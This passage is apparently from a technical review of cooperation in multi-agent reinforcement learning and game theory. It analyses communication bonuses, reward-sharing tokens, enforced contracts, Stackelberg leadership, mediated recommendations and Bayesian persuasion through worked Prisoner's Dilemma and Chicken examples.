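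In the message experiment, the bonus applied only to the choice of message. The agents' movements still trained on apples alone, so the original dilemma remained, with each agent doing best by eating while others cleaned. In Cleanup, the best setting was α = 0, which means that the part of the network that chose messages didn't train on apples at all. Training therefore didn't reward it for misleading a listener to get more apples. This removes the conflict of interest that makes free talk unreliable, but only because the designer stopped the agent's own apples from affecting what it learned to say.

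Jaques and colleagues also found that agents that were influenced by messages more often tended to earn more individual reward. Across 100 training set-ups, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They take this as evidence that the messages helped listeners. The correlation is suggestive, but a set-up that produces better learners could raise both influence and reward.

High scores in Harvest can also come from having fewer agents picking apples, rather than from restraint. Jaques and colleagues discarded runs in which one agent had never learned to pick apples, because the other four then find it easier not to overharvest. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in a version of Harvest where a beam temporarily removes its target from play. Agents there learned to remove their rivals, and the apples lasted because fewer agents were picking them. The beam in the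 influence experiments imposes a fine instead. The influence agents also scored higher when Jaques and colleagues multiplied the group's reward by a measure of how equally the agents shared it, which makes it less likely that they won by excluding others.

### Training terms for speakers and listeners

A speaker gets no influence bonus until a listener reacts to its messages. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles et al., 2019) therefore adds one training term to encourage positive signalling in the speaker and another to encourage positive listening in the listener.

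The speaker's term favours using all symbols about equally often overall, but fewer of them in any one situation. The target for each situation is usually half the maximum unpredictability. With four symbols, this is as unpredictable as an even choice between two, so a speaker could meet it by using one pair when the river is clean and the other pair when it is dirty. The listener's term favours a large difference between its action probabilities and an estimate of what they would be without messages. The terms are meant to give each agent something to learn from while the other is still behaving at random, but neither specifies what a symbol should mean or what the right response is.

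Eccles and colleagues tested the terms on two tasks in which both agents always received the same reward, so neither was a social dilemma. In one, the speaker and the listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. Without the extra terms, the agents scored exactly what they could have without a channel. With either term, they learned to use the channel in most runs. In the other task, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find a treasure but not reach it, while its partner could reach it but had to search slowly. Both terms raised the reward and made communication more consistent, but agents often learned only a partial solution, in which, for example, the speaker reported on only one tunnel and left its partner to search the rest.

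The same team tried the influence bonus in both tasks and found no gain in the first and no significant gain in the second. They explain the first result by noting that the messages that most influence a given listener need not depend on what the speaker sees, which is the same gap as in the coin-tossing example. These findings count against the idea that influence is enough to create a useful code, but they don't show whether the Cleanup and Harvest results would replicate.

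In the running Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a listener that cooperates after receiving x gives up at least 1 point each time. If the listening term adds less than this loss, the listener still learns to defect. If it adds more, the listener cooperates after x because the designer rewards it for reacting, and a self-interested speaker then gains by sending x and defecting.

### Suggestions that the listener has to weigh

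In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, Jin, Wei and Montana (2025) have agents suggest actions to one another. Each agent learns a policy for itself and a suggested policy for every other agent, based on its own reward. It shares these suggestions and its own action probabilities. Training penalises an agent when its policy moves away from what others have suggested to it, and when its suggestions move away from what the others actually do. Jin and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind gives a lower bound on the group's total reward, so agents that increase it can raise the total without seeing one another's rewards.

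A simplified version shows what this does to the running example. Both players want their partner to cooperate, whatever they plan to do themselves, so let each one suggest that the other always cooperate. A player that cooperates with probability p departs from the suggestion by 1 − p on each of its two actions. If it loses w times the sum of the squares, the penalty is 2w(1 − p)². When both players do the best they can given each other's behaviour, each cooperates with probability

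p = (4w − 1)/(4w + 1),

which is 60% at w = 1 and about 90% at w = 5. At w = ¼ or less, they never cooperate.

Jin and colleagues tested suggestion sharing on small versions of Cleanup and Harvest, a navigation task, and a hunting task in which approaching the prey counts as cooperating. With two hunters, the hunting payoffs are T = 0, R = −1, P = −3 and S = −4, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two hunters learned to cooperate nearly all the time. Over five runs per task, suggestion sharing matched or beat most of the methods that share value estimates or policies. Performance dropped sharply when the weight of the penalty was set to zero.

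Jin and colleagues emphasise that they leave the environment's rewards unchanged, but the agents also train on a penalty, and the zero-weight test suggests that the suggestions work because of it. A truly self-interested agent would drop the penalty and keep sending suggestions. In the simplified version with w = 5, it could defect every time against a partner that cooperates 95% of the time, earning 4.8 points a round instead of the 2.9 it would earn by following the rules. Its partner would get almost nothing. Jin and colleagues list among the method's limitations that it assumes agents share their suggestions truthfully and that it needs a policy for every pair of agents, which scales poorly to large groups.

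### Messages whose meanings are fixed in advance

Designers can give agents a code instead of having them invent one. Crandall and co-authors did this with a set of speech acts in *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), which Jaques and colleagues cite as an example of hand-crafted communication. A fixed vocabulary rules out several of the failures described earlier, such as opposite codes that both earn full reward and agents that strangers can't understand.

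Shared meanings don't change the payoffs, so "I will cooperate" is still an empty promise in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In a repeated one, they can spare agents a lot of trial and error. If an agent sends "cooperate, or I will defect from now on" and the discount factor is 0.8, a listener that understands and believes the message can compare a discounted total of 15 for cooperating with 9 for defecting. A listener that has to learn what the symbols mean may first have to defect and be punished, and by then cooperation has broken down.

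### Tokens that carry reward

In *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues turn messages into rewards. Their protocol, MATE, runs after every step:

1. Each agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected, counting both its latest reward and its estimate of future rewards. If so, it sends a token of value x to its neighbours, which adds x to their reward.
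2. An agent that receives a token checks whether its own situation, with the token included, is at least as good as it expected. It replies with +x if so and with −x if not.
3. Each agent adds the largest token and the lowest reply it received to its own reward, and learns from the total.

An agent that profits at a neighbour's expense will therefore send a token, get a rejection and lose x. In the running example, suppose that two cooperators accept each other's tokens, a cooperator rejects the token of a defector that exploits it, and two defectors exchange nothing. With x = 1, the payoffs become:

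| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator now brings 4 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector brings no advantage, so the game is no longer a dilemma. The tokens also add reward, so two cooperators now get 10 points between them, up from 6 in the original game.

Phan and colleagues compared MATE with other methods on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Harvest and Coin. In Coin, an agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. MATE was the best method in Coin with two or four agents and in Harvest with twelve. In Harvest with six, most methods did equally well, including ordinary learning without messages. The first step of the protocol, in which agents judge their situation, mattered a great deal. When agents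 did this by comparing their latest reward with their past average, ignoring the future, they ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though they had the same tokens.

Phan and colleagues then had one agent ignore the protocol entirely, never send tokens, or ignore the replies to its tokens. In Coin with four agents, each kind of deviation reduced cooperation, though the group still did better than ordinary learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, one deviator made no difference. These tests measured how well the group did, not whether deviating benefits the deviator. In the running example with x = 1, it does. An agent that ignores replies gets 4 for cooperating with a cooperator (its usual 3 points plus the token it receives) and 5 for defecting.

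MATE kept some of its advantage when messages were lost. Phan and colleagues made each attempt to send or receive a message fail with a set probability. In Coin, cooperation fell at a failure rate of just 10%. In Harvest, where agents communicate only with those they can see, cooperation held at rates up to 40%. Even at 80%, MATE stayed ahead of ordinary learning in Coin and ahead of the other methods on most measures in Harvest.

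Sensitivity to token size was a bigger weakness. In Coin with four agents, only a token value of x = 1 worked well. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to keep away and took the coins itself. In Harvest, tokens worth more than 2 made rewarding each other more profitable for agents than picking apples.

In the successor paper *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a MATE token in the Prisoner's Dilemma must be at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3. In the running example, the minimum is 1. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave the dilemma unchanged but raise the minimum to 10.

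DRIVE bases its incentives on agents' rewards instead of using a fixed token. An agent whose situation is at least as good as expected tells its neighbours its latest reward. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own average reward and sends back the difference, which both agents use to adjust their rewards. For example, if a defector reports 5 to a cooperator that has been averaging 0, the reply is −5, so the defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 5. Because the adjustment scales with the payoffs, it needs no retuning. In a test on a Prisoner's Dilemma, DRIVE kept agents cooperating after the payoffs changed, while a rival method that learns its own incentives did well at first and then deteriorated.

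DRIVE also reintroduces the familiar problem of misreporting, because the adjustment depends on the reward the defector reports. If the defector reported 0, the reply would also be 0 and the defector would keep its 5 points. MATE avoids this because agents never disclose their rewards.

### Contracts that the simulator enforces

A contract is the most direct way to make a message count. The negotiation game of Cao and colleagues already had a similar channel, because an accepted proposal took effect. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) let learning agents sign contracts in games where two players can gain by allying against a third.

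In the simplest example, three players each choose one of two actions. A player whose choice differs from both of the others gets nothing, and the remaining players share 1 point. Suppose one player always makes the same choice. If the other two both choose the opposite, they get ½ each, whereas if they both copy it, all three get ⅓. But a player that chooses the opposite alone gets nothing, so choosing it is only as good as copying if the player is certain its partner will do the same. Ordinary learners ended up copying. An enforced contract would make a player certain of its partner's choice, but an encouraging message would not. In a toy model of economic competition, agents with contracts did better than agents without them.

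Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out in *Get It in Writing* that agents sign contracts that fix their actions only if everybody gains in the original rewards. No agent in Cleanup would agree to clean the river, because cleaning earns nothing. The paper's contracts therefore leave agents free to choose their actions and transfer reward between them depending on what they do. In Cleanup, one agent might offer another 1 point for each square of river it cleans. If a clean square is worth two extra apples to the first agent, both come out ahead.

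In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, let a defector pay t points to a cooperator. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Row defects** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − t instead of 5, so the gain from defecting disappears once t reaches 2. Cooperating against a defector earns t instead of 0, which matches the 1 point for defecting once t reaches 1. The smallest transfer that removes the gain in both cases is therefore 2, the same threshold as for the fine for false promises in the opening section. Any larger transfer makes cooperation strictly better. A smaller transfer can still change the game. At t = 1.5, a defector gets 3.5 against a cooperator and the exploited cooperator gets 1.5, which turns the game into Chicken.

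Self-interested agents have a good reason to sign, because with t = 2.5 they can expect 3 points each if they accept and 1 each if they refuse. But the promise has to be enforceable. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast contracts with gifts, which agents can make at any time but never have to. Suppose a player offers to give 2.5 points to a partner that cooperates. Once the partner has cooperated, the player does better to keep the points, so the offer isn't credible.

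Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents can write detailed enough contracts and everybody can observe the full state of the game, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. The proposer offers a deal that leaves the others no worse off than without it, and keeps the rest of the reward. In the running example, Row could ask for 2 points on signing, on top of a fine of 2.5 for defecting. Both would then cooperate, leaving Row with 5 and Column with 1, which is what Column would have got without the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues describe this as clearly unfair in some settings.

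The theorem concerns equilibria, which learning agents may not reach. In the deep-learning experiments, a special training procedure for contracts roughly matched or beat a single controller of all the agents in complex games, including Cleanup and Harvest. In several of the games, an ordinary learning algorithm with contracts also came close to the best possible result.

### Have the agents solved the dilemma or lost it?

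The table shows what a player of the running example gains by defecting under each remedy, according to whatever it trains on:

| Remedy | Gain against a cooperator | Gain against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Influence bonus for messages only | 2 | 1 |
| Messages with fixed meanings | 2 | 1 |
| Suggestion sharing (simplified, w = 5) | −8 | −9 |
| MATE with a token of 1 | −1 | 0 |
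| DRIVE, with truthful reports | −3 | −4 |
| Contract with a transfer of 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Only the influence bonus for messages and the fixed meanings leave the dilemma in place, and neither can produce lasting cooperation between self-interested players who meet once. The remedies that can produce it all change the payoffs or the training objective so that cooperating is the better choice. Because this removes the dilemma, the agents arguably haven't learned to solve it.

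The designers reply that people get out of social dilemmas in much the same way. Fishing fleets have quotas, with fines for boats that exceed them, and businesses sign contracts because a court will enforce them. These arrangements also work by changing what people gain from acting selfishly, and people don't consider that a flaw.

This is a good defence of contracts. The agents decide whether to sign based on their original rewards, so self-interest alone leads them into the new game. Contracts also only move points between agents, so a higher total means that the group really did better. The defence is weaker for bonuses and penalties that a designer builds into the agents, because a self-interested agent would have no reason to accept them. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment that let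 such built-in motives evolve. Altruistic motives did not evolve when an agent's success depended only on its own reward, but they could when its success depended on its group's. Tokens are an intermediate case. They resemble thanks and complaints, but they affect only agents that choose to count them.

Real institutions also spend resources on enforcement, which these simulations leave out. In the contract experiments, the simulator records what every agent does and transfers the points automatically, so agents can't break a contract. Outside a simulator, somebody has to check who cleaned the river and make the others pay. In the running example, cooperation gives each player 2 extra points a round, so if enforcing a contract used up more than 4 points a round, the pair would be worse off than under mutual defection.

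## When would a follower do what a leader's message says?

Following a leader is voluntary, which is how *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) distinguishes leadership from authority. Unlike the parties to a contract, followers are not bound to do what the leader says. A self-interested follower will therefore act on a leader's message only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by ignoring the message. This condition is called an obedience constraint. A leader might satisfy it by moving first, by promising to respond in a certain way to what the follower does, by recommending actions to several players at once, or by giving followers information they lack.

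### Moving first

The standard model of a first mover is the Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader picks a strategy, which may involve randomising, and can't change it afterwards. The follower observes the strategy and chooses its best response. The leader therefore picks the strategy x that maximises u(x, B(x)), where B(x) is the follower's best response to x and u is the leader's payoff. In the resulting Stackelberg equilibrium, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the leader accounts for how its choice changes the follower's.

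Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which this is worth a lot (the leader's payoff comes first):

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Playing up earns the leader 1 point more than playing down, whatever the follower does. So if both move at once, the leader plays up, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader commits to down, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. The leader does even better by committing to play up slightly less than half the time, because the follower still prefers right and the leader averages almost 3.5. Committing to down requires no randomising and raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, so Garrido-Merchán is wrong to claim that a leader that can't randomise gains nothing from commitment.

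The follower has to see the commitment. Otherwise, it will expect the leader to play up and will play left, and a leader that has committed to down gets a payoff of only 1.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a follower defects even against a leader that has visibly cooperated. Randomising doesn't help the leader either. If it commits to cooperating with probability p, the follower still defects and the leader's average payoff is 1 − p. The leader's best choice is therefore p = 0, and the Stackelberg equilibrium is mutual defection. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, call this style of leadership autocratic. It cannot change the action of a follower that has a dominant strategy.

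### Promising a response

Babajanyan and colleagues get cooperation by changing the order of moves. The leader announces how it will respond to each action, the follower acts, and the leader acts last. If the follower defects, the leader defects too. If the follower cooperates, the leader cooperates with probability q.

In the running example, the follower gets 1 by defecting and 3q on average by cooperating, so it cooperates if q is above 1/3. The leader then averages 3q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 2q. The follower cooperates out of self-interest, so only the leader has to bind itself.

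With q = 1, both players get 3. But the leader earns more with a lower q, and its best choice is barely above 1/3, where the follower gets hardly more than it would from mutual defection. Babajanyan and colleagues call the first kind of leader egalitarian and the second exploiting. The last two columns of the table concern whether the leader will keep its promise:

| q | Follower's payoff | Leader's payoff | Total | Leader's gain from always defecting instead | Rounds of punishment needed per broken promise |
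|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | more than 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3.67 | 5.67 | 1.33 | more than 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 0.8 | more than 0.25 |

When the leader exploits a cooperating follower by defecting, the two players earn 5 points in total instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated.

Once the follower has cooperated, the leader gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so something has to hold it to its word. It might be a loss of prestige, which would have to exceed the leader's average gain from deceiving, 2q. Or the players might meet repeatedly, without knowing which round is the last, and the follower might punish each broken promise by defecting for some number of rounds. A broken promise gains the leader 2q and each round of punishment takes 4 − 2q from it, so the leader does better to be honest if the number of punishment rounds is above q/(2 − q). (A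 number below 1 means that the follower punishes only some of the broken promises.)

By this calculation, an exploiting leader is more trustworthy than a fair one, because it has less to gain by breaking its word and more to lose from punishment. An exploited follower also loses little by punishing. At q = 0.4, each round of punishment takes 3.2 points from the leader and only 0.2 from the follower, whereas at q = 1 both lose 2. Babajanyan and colleagues conclude that a follower with little power to punish may prefer an unfair promise that the leader would keep to a fair one that the leader would break.

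A promise to cooperate only some of the time is hard to check, which weakens this argument. If q = 1, a single defection against a cooperating follower proves that the leader lied. But if q = 0.4, an honest leader defects against a cooperator 60% of the time, so the follower needs a long record to detect cheating. Babajanyan and colleagues assume that the follower learns of each deception before the next round, although they concede that in practice the follower would have to study statistics on the leader's behaviour. They also doubt that people would accept a very small share, because people often reject lopsided offers in bargaining experiments.

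The paper's real-world example is a policy against corruption in Armenia. The government paid officials extra wages to discourage bribery, and it kept paying them even though the officials still took some bribes. In the model, the official is the exploiting leader and the government is the follower. The parallel is loose because the paper doesn't estimate the payoffs, and because the government could also prosecute officials who took too many bribes, an option the game doesn't include.

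### Recommending actions

A leader can also tell each player what to do. This can help only if a player sometimes wants to follow the instruction, as in Chicken. Garrido-Merchán uses a version of Chicken with larger payoffs than the one in the opening section. Swerving is the cooperative action.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

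In two equilibria, one player swerves and the other goes straight, for a total payoff of 9. In a third, each player swerves with probability 2/3. Either action then earns 4.67 on average, for a total of 9.33, but the players crash one time in nine. If both swerved, they would get 12 between them, but each would then want to go straight. A player that could visibly commit to going straight would get 7 and leave the other with 2, so moving first in this game mostly benefits the leader.

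Now suppose that a mediator draws a pair of actions at random, from probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player only its own action. If neither player can gain by disobeying, the result is a correlated equilibrium. To find the best one, let a be the probability that the mediator recommends swerving to both. Let b be the probability that it tells Row to swerve and Column to go straight, and also the probability of the reverse. Let c be the probability that it tells both to go straight. (Treating the players alike loses nothing, because averaging any set of recommendations with its mirror image keeps the total the same and leaves both players willing to obey.)

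1. A player that hears "swerve" knows that the other has heard "swerve" or "straight", with weights a and b. Obeying is worth 6a + 2b and going straight is worth 7a. The player obeys if a is at most 2b.
2. A player that hears "straight" compares 7b for obeying with 6b + 2c for swerving. It obeys if b is at least 2c.
3. Crashes earn nothing, so the mediator should set c = 0. Then a + 2b = 1, and the first condition becomes a ≤ 1 − a, so a can be at most 1/2.
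4. The total payoff is 12a + 9(1 − a), or 9 + 3a. At a = 1/2 it is 10.5.

The mediator should therefore tell both players to swerve half of the time, and tell one to go straight and the other to swerve the rest of the time, with each player going straight in a quarter of all cases. Each player then averages 5.25. A player told to swerve thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will swerve too. Both actions are then worth 4.67 to that player, so it is just willing to obey. If the mediator recommended mutual swerving any more often, players would start to disobey. The players' combined average therefore cannot rise from 10.5 towards 12 unless somebody changes the payoffs.

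The recommendations also have to be private. If a player could see that both had been told to swerve, it would go straight and collect 7. This is a problem when the leader is also a player, because whoever draws the recommendations knows both. The mediator therefore has to be an outsider or a device the players can't inspect. Such a device is easy to build in a simulation. Garrido-Merchán describes it as a random seed that the designer shares among the agents, each of which reads only its own part, but the agents then depend on the seed whenever they act.

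Recommendations don't help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, again because defection dominates. Suppose a player is told to cooperate, and the other player has been told to cooperate with weight a or to defect with weight b. Obeying is worth 3a and defecting is worth 5a + b, so the player obeys only if 2a + b is zero or less. Weights can't be negative, so both must be zero, which means the mediator never recommends cooperation.

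In Cleanup, a leader that names the next agent to clean the river can expect that agent to obey only if cleaning brings it more apples than it gives up. That could happen when pollution is close to the level at which apples stop growing and no other agent is about to clean. As in Chicken, each agent would still do better if another cleaned, but it would do better cleaning the river itself than leaving everyone without apples.

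### Informing followers

So far the followers have known the payoffs. When they don't, a leader can influence them by deciding what they find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender that chooses a rule for generating messages before it learns the facts, and must stick to it. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge knows that 30% of them are guilty, and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would convict no one without an investigation, and 30% of defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3/7 of the innocent. This produces incriminating results for 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge is just willing to convict all of them.

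Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can do just as well by recommending only actions that the receiver will want to take. Persuasion therefore also reduces to choosing recommendations that satisfy an obedience constraint.

The same method works in the two-player public goods game of Orzan and colleagues, where a player who contributes gains 3 points if the pot's growth factor f is 3.5 and loses 1 point if f is 1.5. If the follower thinks there is a 10% chance that f is 3.5 and a 90% chance that it is 1.5, contributing would lose it 0.6 points on average, so it keeps its coins.

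The leader will observe f, and commits in advance to recommend contributing whenever f is 3.5 and in a fraction x of cases when it is 1.5. The follower obeys if 0.1 × 3 is at least 0.9x × 1, so x can be as high as 1/3. The table gives each player's average gain from the follower's contributions. (Each contribution is worth 2f to the leader.)

| What the leader reveals | How often the follower contributes | Follower's gain | Leader's gain |
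|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| The true value of f | 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Recommendations under the best rule | 40% | 0 | 1.6 |

In three quarters of the rounds in which the follower contributes, f is 1.5 and the game is a social dilemma. If the follower knew that f was 1.5, no message would persuade it to contribute. The leader can persuade it only because the follower isn't sure which game it is in. The follower gains nothing on average, as in the limiting case of the exploiting leader. The pair still earns more, because each contribution at f = 1.5 takes 1 point from the follower and gives 3 to the leader.

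Without commitment, the leader would always recommend contributing, and the follower would learn nothing from its messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. Later work has tried to relax this strong assumption.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers reports that are only partly credible. Some follow the announced rule, others contain whatever the leader wants, and the reader can't tell which is which. In the public goods example, suppose that 80% of messages follow the rule and the leader chooses the other 20% freely, always recommending contribution. The leader can compensate by tightening the rule to recommend contributing in only 1/6 of the cases where f is 1.5. The follower then still hears the recommendation in 1/3 of those cases (0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2) and still obeys. This works as long as at least two thirds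 of the messages follow the rule. Below that, the follower hears the recommendation in more than 1/3 of those cases however strict the rule is, so the follower stops contributing altogether and the leader loses all influence.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) find that persuasion can still work when the sender's commitment is imperfect, if the sender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. They show that this condition is typical in broad classes of persuasion games.

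*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) replaces the promise with evidence that the sender can withhold but not fake. The sender repeats one test as often as it can and reveals only the most favourable result. The receiver knows this and discounts the result accordingly. If the sender always wants the same action, some test makes this cherry-picking lead to the same beliefs as a committed rule would. In the public goods example, the leader could run ten tests, each always favourable when f is 3.5 and favourable about 4% of the time when f is 1.5. When f is 1.5, at least one of the ten would then be favourable about a third of the time, which is what the best rule required. But the follower has to know how many tests the leader was able to run. If it thinks the leader could run only one, it will trust a favourable result far too much.

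### Leading by example

Hermalin's leader also knows more than its followers and has a reason to mislead them, but it can't commit to a reporting rule. It can convince them by working hard where they can see it.

In a simple example, a leader and a follower produce output equal to θ times their total effort and split it equally. An effort of e lowers a player's payoff by e²/2. Only the leader knows whether θ is 1 or 2. Each player receives only half of what its effort produces, so both free-ride. Each does best by exerting effort θ/2, although the pair would do best if each exerted θ.

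If θ is 1, a leader that could convince the follower that θ is 2 would raise the follower's effort from 0.5 to 1 and gain 0.25. The leader would therefore claim that θ is 2 whether it is 1 or 2, so the follower has no reason to believe the claim. If the leader instead works first and the follower watches, an honest leader gets 0.375 when θ is 1. A leader that works e to look as if θ is 2 gets (e + 1)/2 − e²/2, which is more than 0.375 until e reaches about 1.21. To convince the follower that θ is 2, the leader must therefore work about 1.21, rather than the 1 it would choose if the follower already knew. A leader that knows θ is 2 is willing to work that hard, because it gets 1.48 if the follower believes it and at most 1 if the follower thinks θ is 1.

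These are the results when θ is 2:

| | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower already knows θ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Follower infers θ from the leader's effort | 1.21 | 1 | 1.48 | 1.71 | 3.19 |
| Best for the pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The pair does better when the follower doesn't know θ, because the leader then has to work harder to convince the follower. This extra effort reduces the leader's free-riding but not the follower's.

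Hermalin also considered leaders that make a visible sacrifice. In this example, giving up 0.25 would be enough to convince followers, because that is all a leader could gain by pretending that θ was 2. But it would leave an honest leader with 1.25, which is less than the leader would get by convincing them through harder work.

Leading by example works only if followers can learn something about their own payoffs from the leader's effort. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the follower already knows that defecting pays more, so it learns nothing about its payoffs from a leader that cooperates. Even when followers can learn something, they have to interpret the leader's action correctly and the leader has to anticipate their response, as Potters and colleagues note in a study of people who contribute one after another. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*,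 object that the model leaves no room for leaders who inspire people. An experiment reported in *Leadership in Teams* found that a leader's example works more through reciprocity than through signalling. An agent trained only on its own reward is motivated by neither inspiration nor reciprocity, so evidence that people follow a leader's example doesn't show that such agents would.

### When followers know too much

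Even a leader that acts visibly and can't go back on its choice may fail if its followers are unsure of one another. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2023) shows this with a model of a joint project.

A leader and several followers each decide whether to join a project. A player who stays out earns 0, and one who joins earns θ − 1 plus the share of the other players who join, where θ measures how good the project is. The leader knows θ and decides first. The followers see the leader's decision, but each has only a noisy private estimate of θ. If everyone joins, each player earns θ, so they all gain whenever θ is above 0.

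Suppose there are two followers, θ is 0.2 and the leader has joined. If both followers join, everyone gets 0.2. If only one follower joins, it gets −0.3, so a follower should join only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to join. If neither follower joins, the leader gets −0.8.

When the followers' estimates of θ are vague, the leader's decision is their best evidence. The leader would never join if θ were below 0, so when it joins, the followers know that θ is at least 0 and could be much higher. Joining then looks worthwhile whatever their own estimates are, and each follower knows that the other will reason the same way. Kyriazis and Lou prove that if the estimates are noisy enough, the only rational outcome is for the leader to join exactly when θ is above 0 and for the followers to copy it.

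A follower with a precise estimate already knows that θ is about 0.2, so it learns little from the leader's decision. It still has to guess what the other follower will do, so staying out can be as reasonable as joining. A leader that expects this may stay out too, even though it knows the project is good. As the followers' estimates become almost perfect, this can happen for any θ between 0 and (n − 1)/(2n), where n is the number of followers. The upper limit is 0.25 with two followers and 0.45 with ten.

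The result shows that leadership can fail among well-informed followers, but not that it usually will, because joining together is also reasonable. Kyriazis and Lou point out that the model also leaves out free-riding. Its followers want to join if the others do, so the game is more like a Stag Hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

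## Can agents learn to lead and to follow?

The leaders in the previous section knew how their followers would respond. A learning leader has to discover this, which is difficult because the value of its policy depends on what the followers learn from it. Suppose a leader tries tit-for-tat in the repeated version of the running Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), cooperating in the first round and then copying the follower's last move. Against a follower that has learned to defect, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so always defecting looks slightly better. Tit-for-tat earns more than always defecting only after the follower has learned that cooperating with a tit-for-tat leader brings it 3 points a round.

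### Training on two levels

One solution is to nest the followers' training inside the leader's. The leader holds its policy fixed while the followers train until they can't improve. It then plays against them and adjusts its policy slightly, and the followers start training again. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) shows when the best leader policy in this process is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The followers must reach a best response to every policy the leader tries, and the leader must be trained only on its reward against that best response.

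They illustrate the second condition with two players who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. The follower gets very little reward at the leader's favourite, so it takes a long time to learn to go there. A leader that also collected reward while the follower was learning didn't reliably learn to insist on its favourite, because the other restaurant gave it reward sooner. Gerstgrasser and Parkes accept that counting reward from the learning period can be the right objective if, for example, the followers are people who need time to adjust. In a separate test, they tried to save time by letting the follower keep what it had learned under the leader's previous policy, but this could leave the pair stuck at the follower's favourite.

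Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, analyse how much experience a leader with several followers needs. Over K games, their learning method's average shortfall per game shrinks roughly with 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many games. But the proof assumes that the leader knows everybody's rewards and that the followers are myopic, caring only about their reward in the current step. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover followers that a leader could influence with a threat. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a myopic follower always defects because retaliation would come only in later rounds.

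### Why a leader may never learn to make a threat

Since nested training is slow, it is tempting to use followers that respond optimally at once. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that a reinforcement learner may then fail to learn how to lead. Their proof uses a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with 3 added to every payoff to avoid negative numbers (the leader's payoff comes first):

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
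|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Leader defects** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

The follower has the usual temptation to defect, but the leader does better by cooperating whatever the follower does. In a single round, the leader therefore cooperates and gets 1, while the follower defects and gets 3. In repeated play, the leader can do better with tit-for-tat, which makes the follower cooperate. The leader then gets 3 a round and the follower gets 2. The game is not a true social dilemma, because only one player is tempted to defect. The follower is worse off when the leader succeeds, although their combined payoff rises from 4 to 5 a round.

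The leader remembers only the follower's last move. Apart from its opening move, it has four policies to choose from:

| After cooperation, the leader | After defection, the leader | Follower's best response | What the leader experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | always defect | cooperating after a defection earns 1 |
| cooperates | defects | always cooperate | cooperating after cooperation earns 3 |
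| defects | cooperates | always defect | cooperating after a defection earns 1 |
| defects | defects | always defect | defecting after a defection earns 0 |

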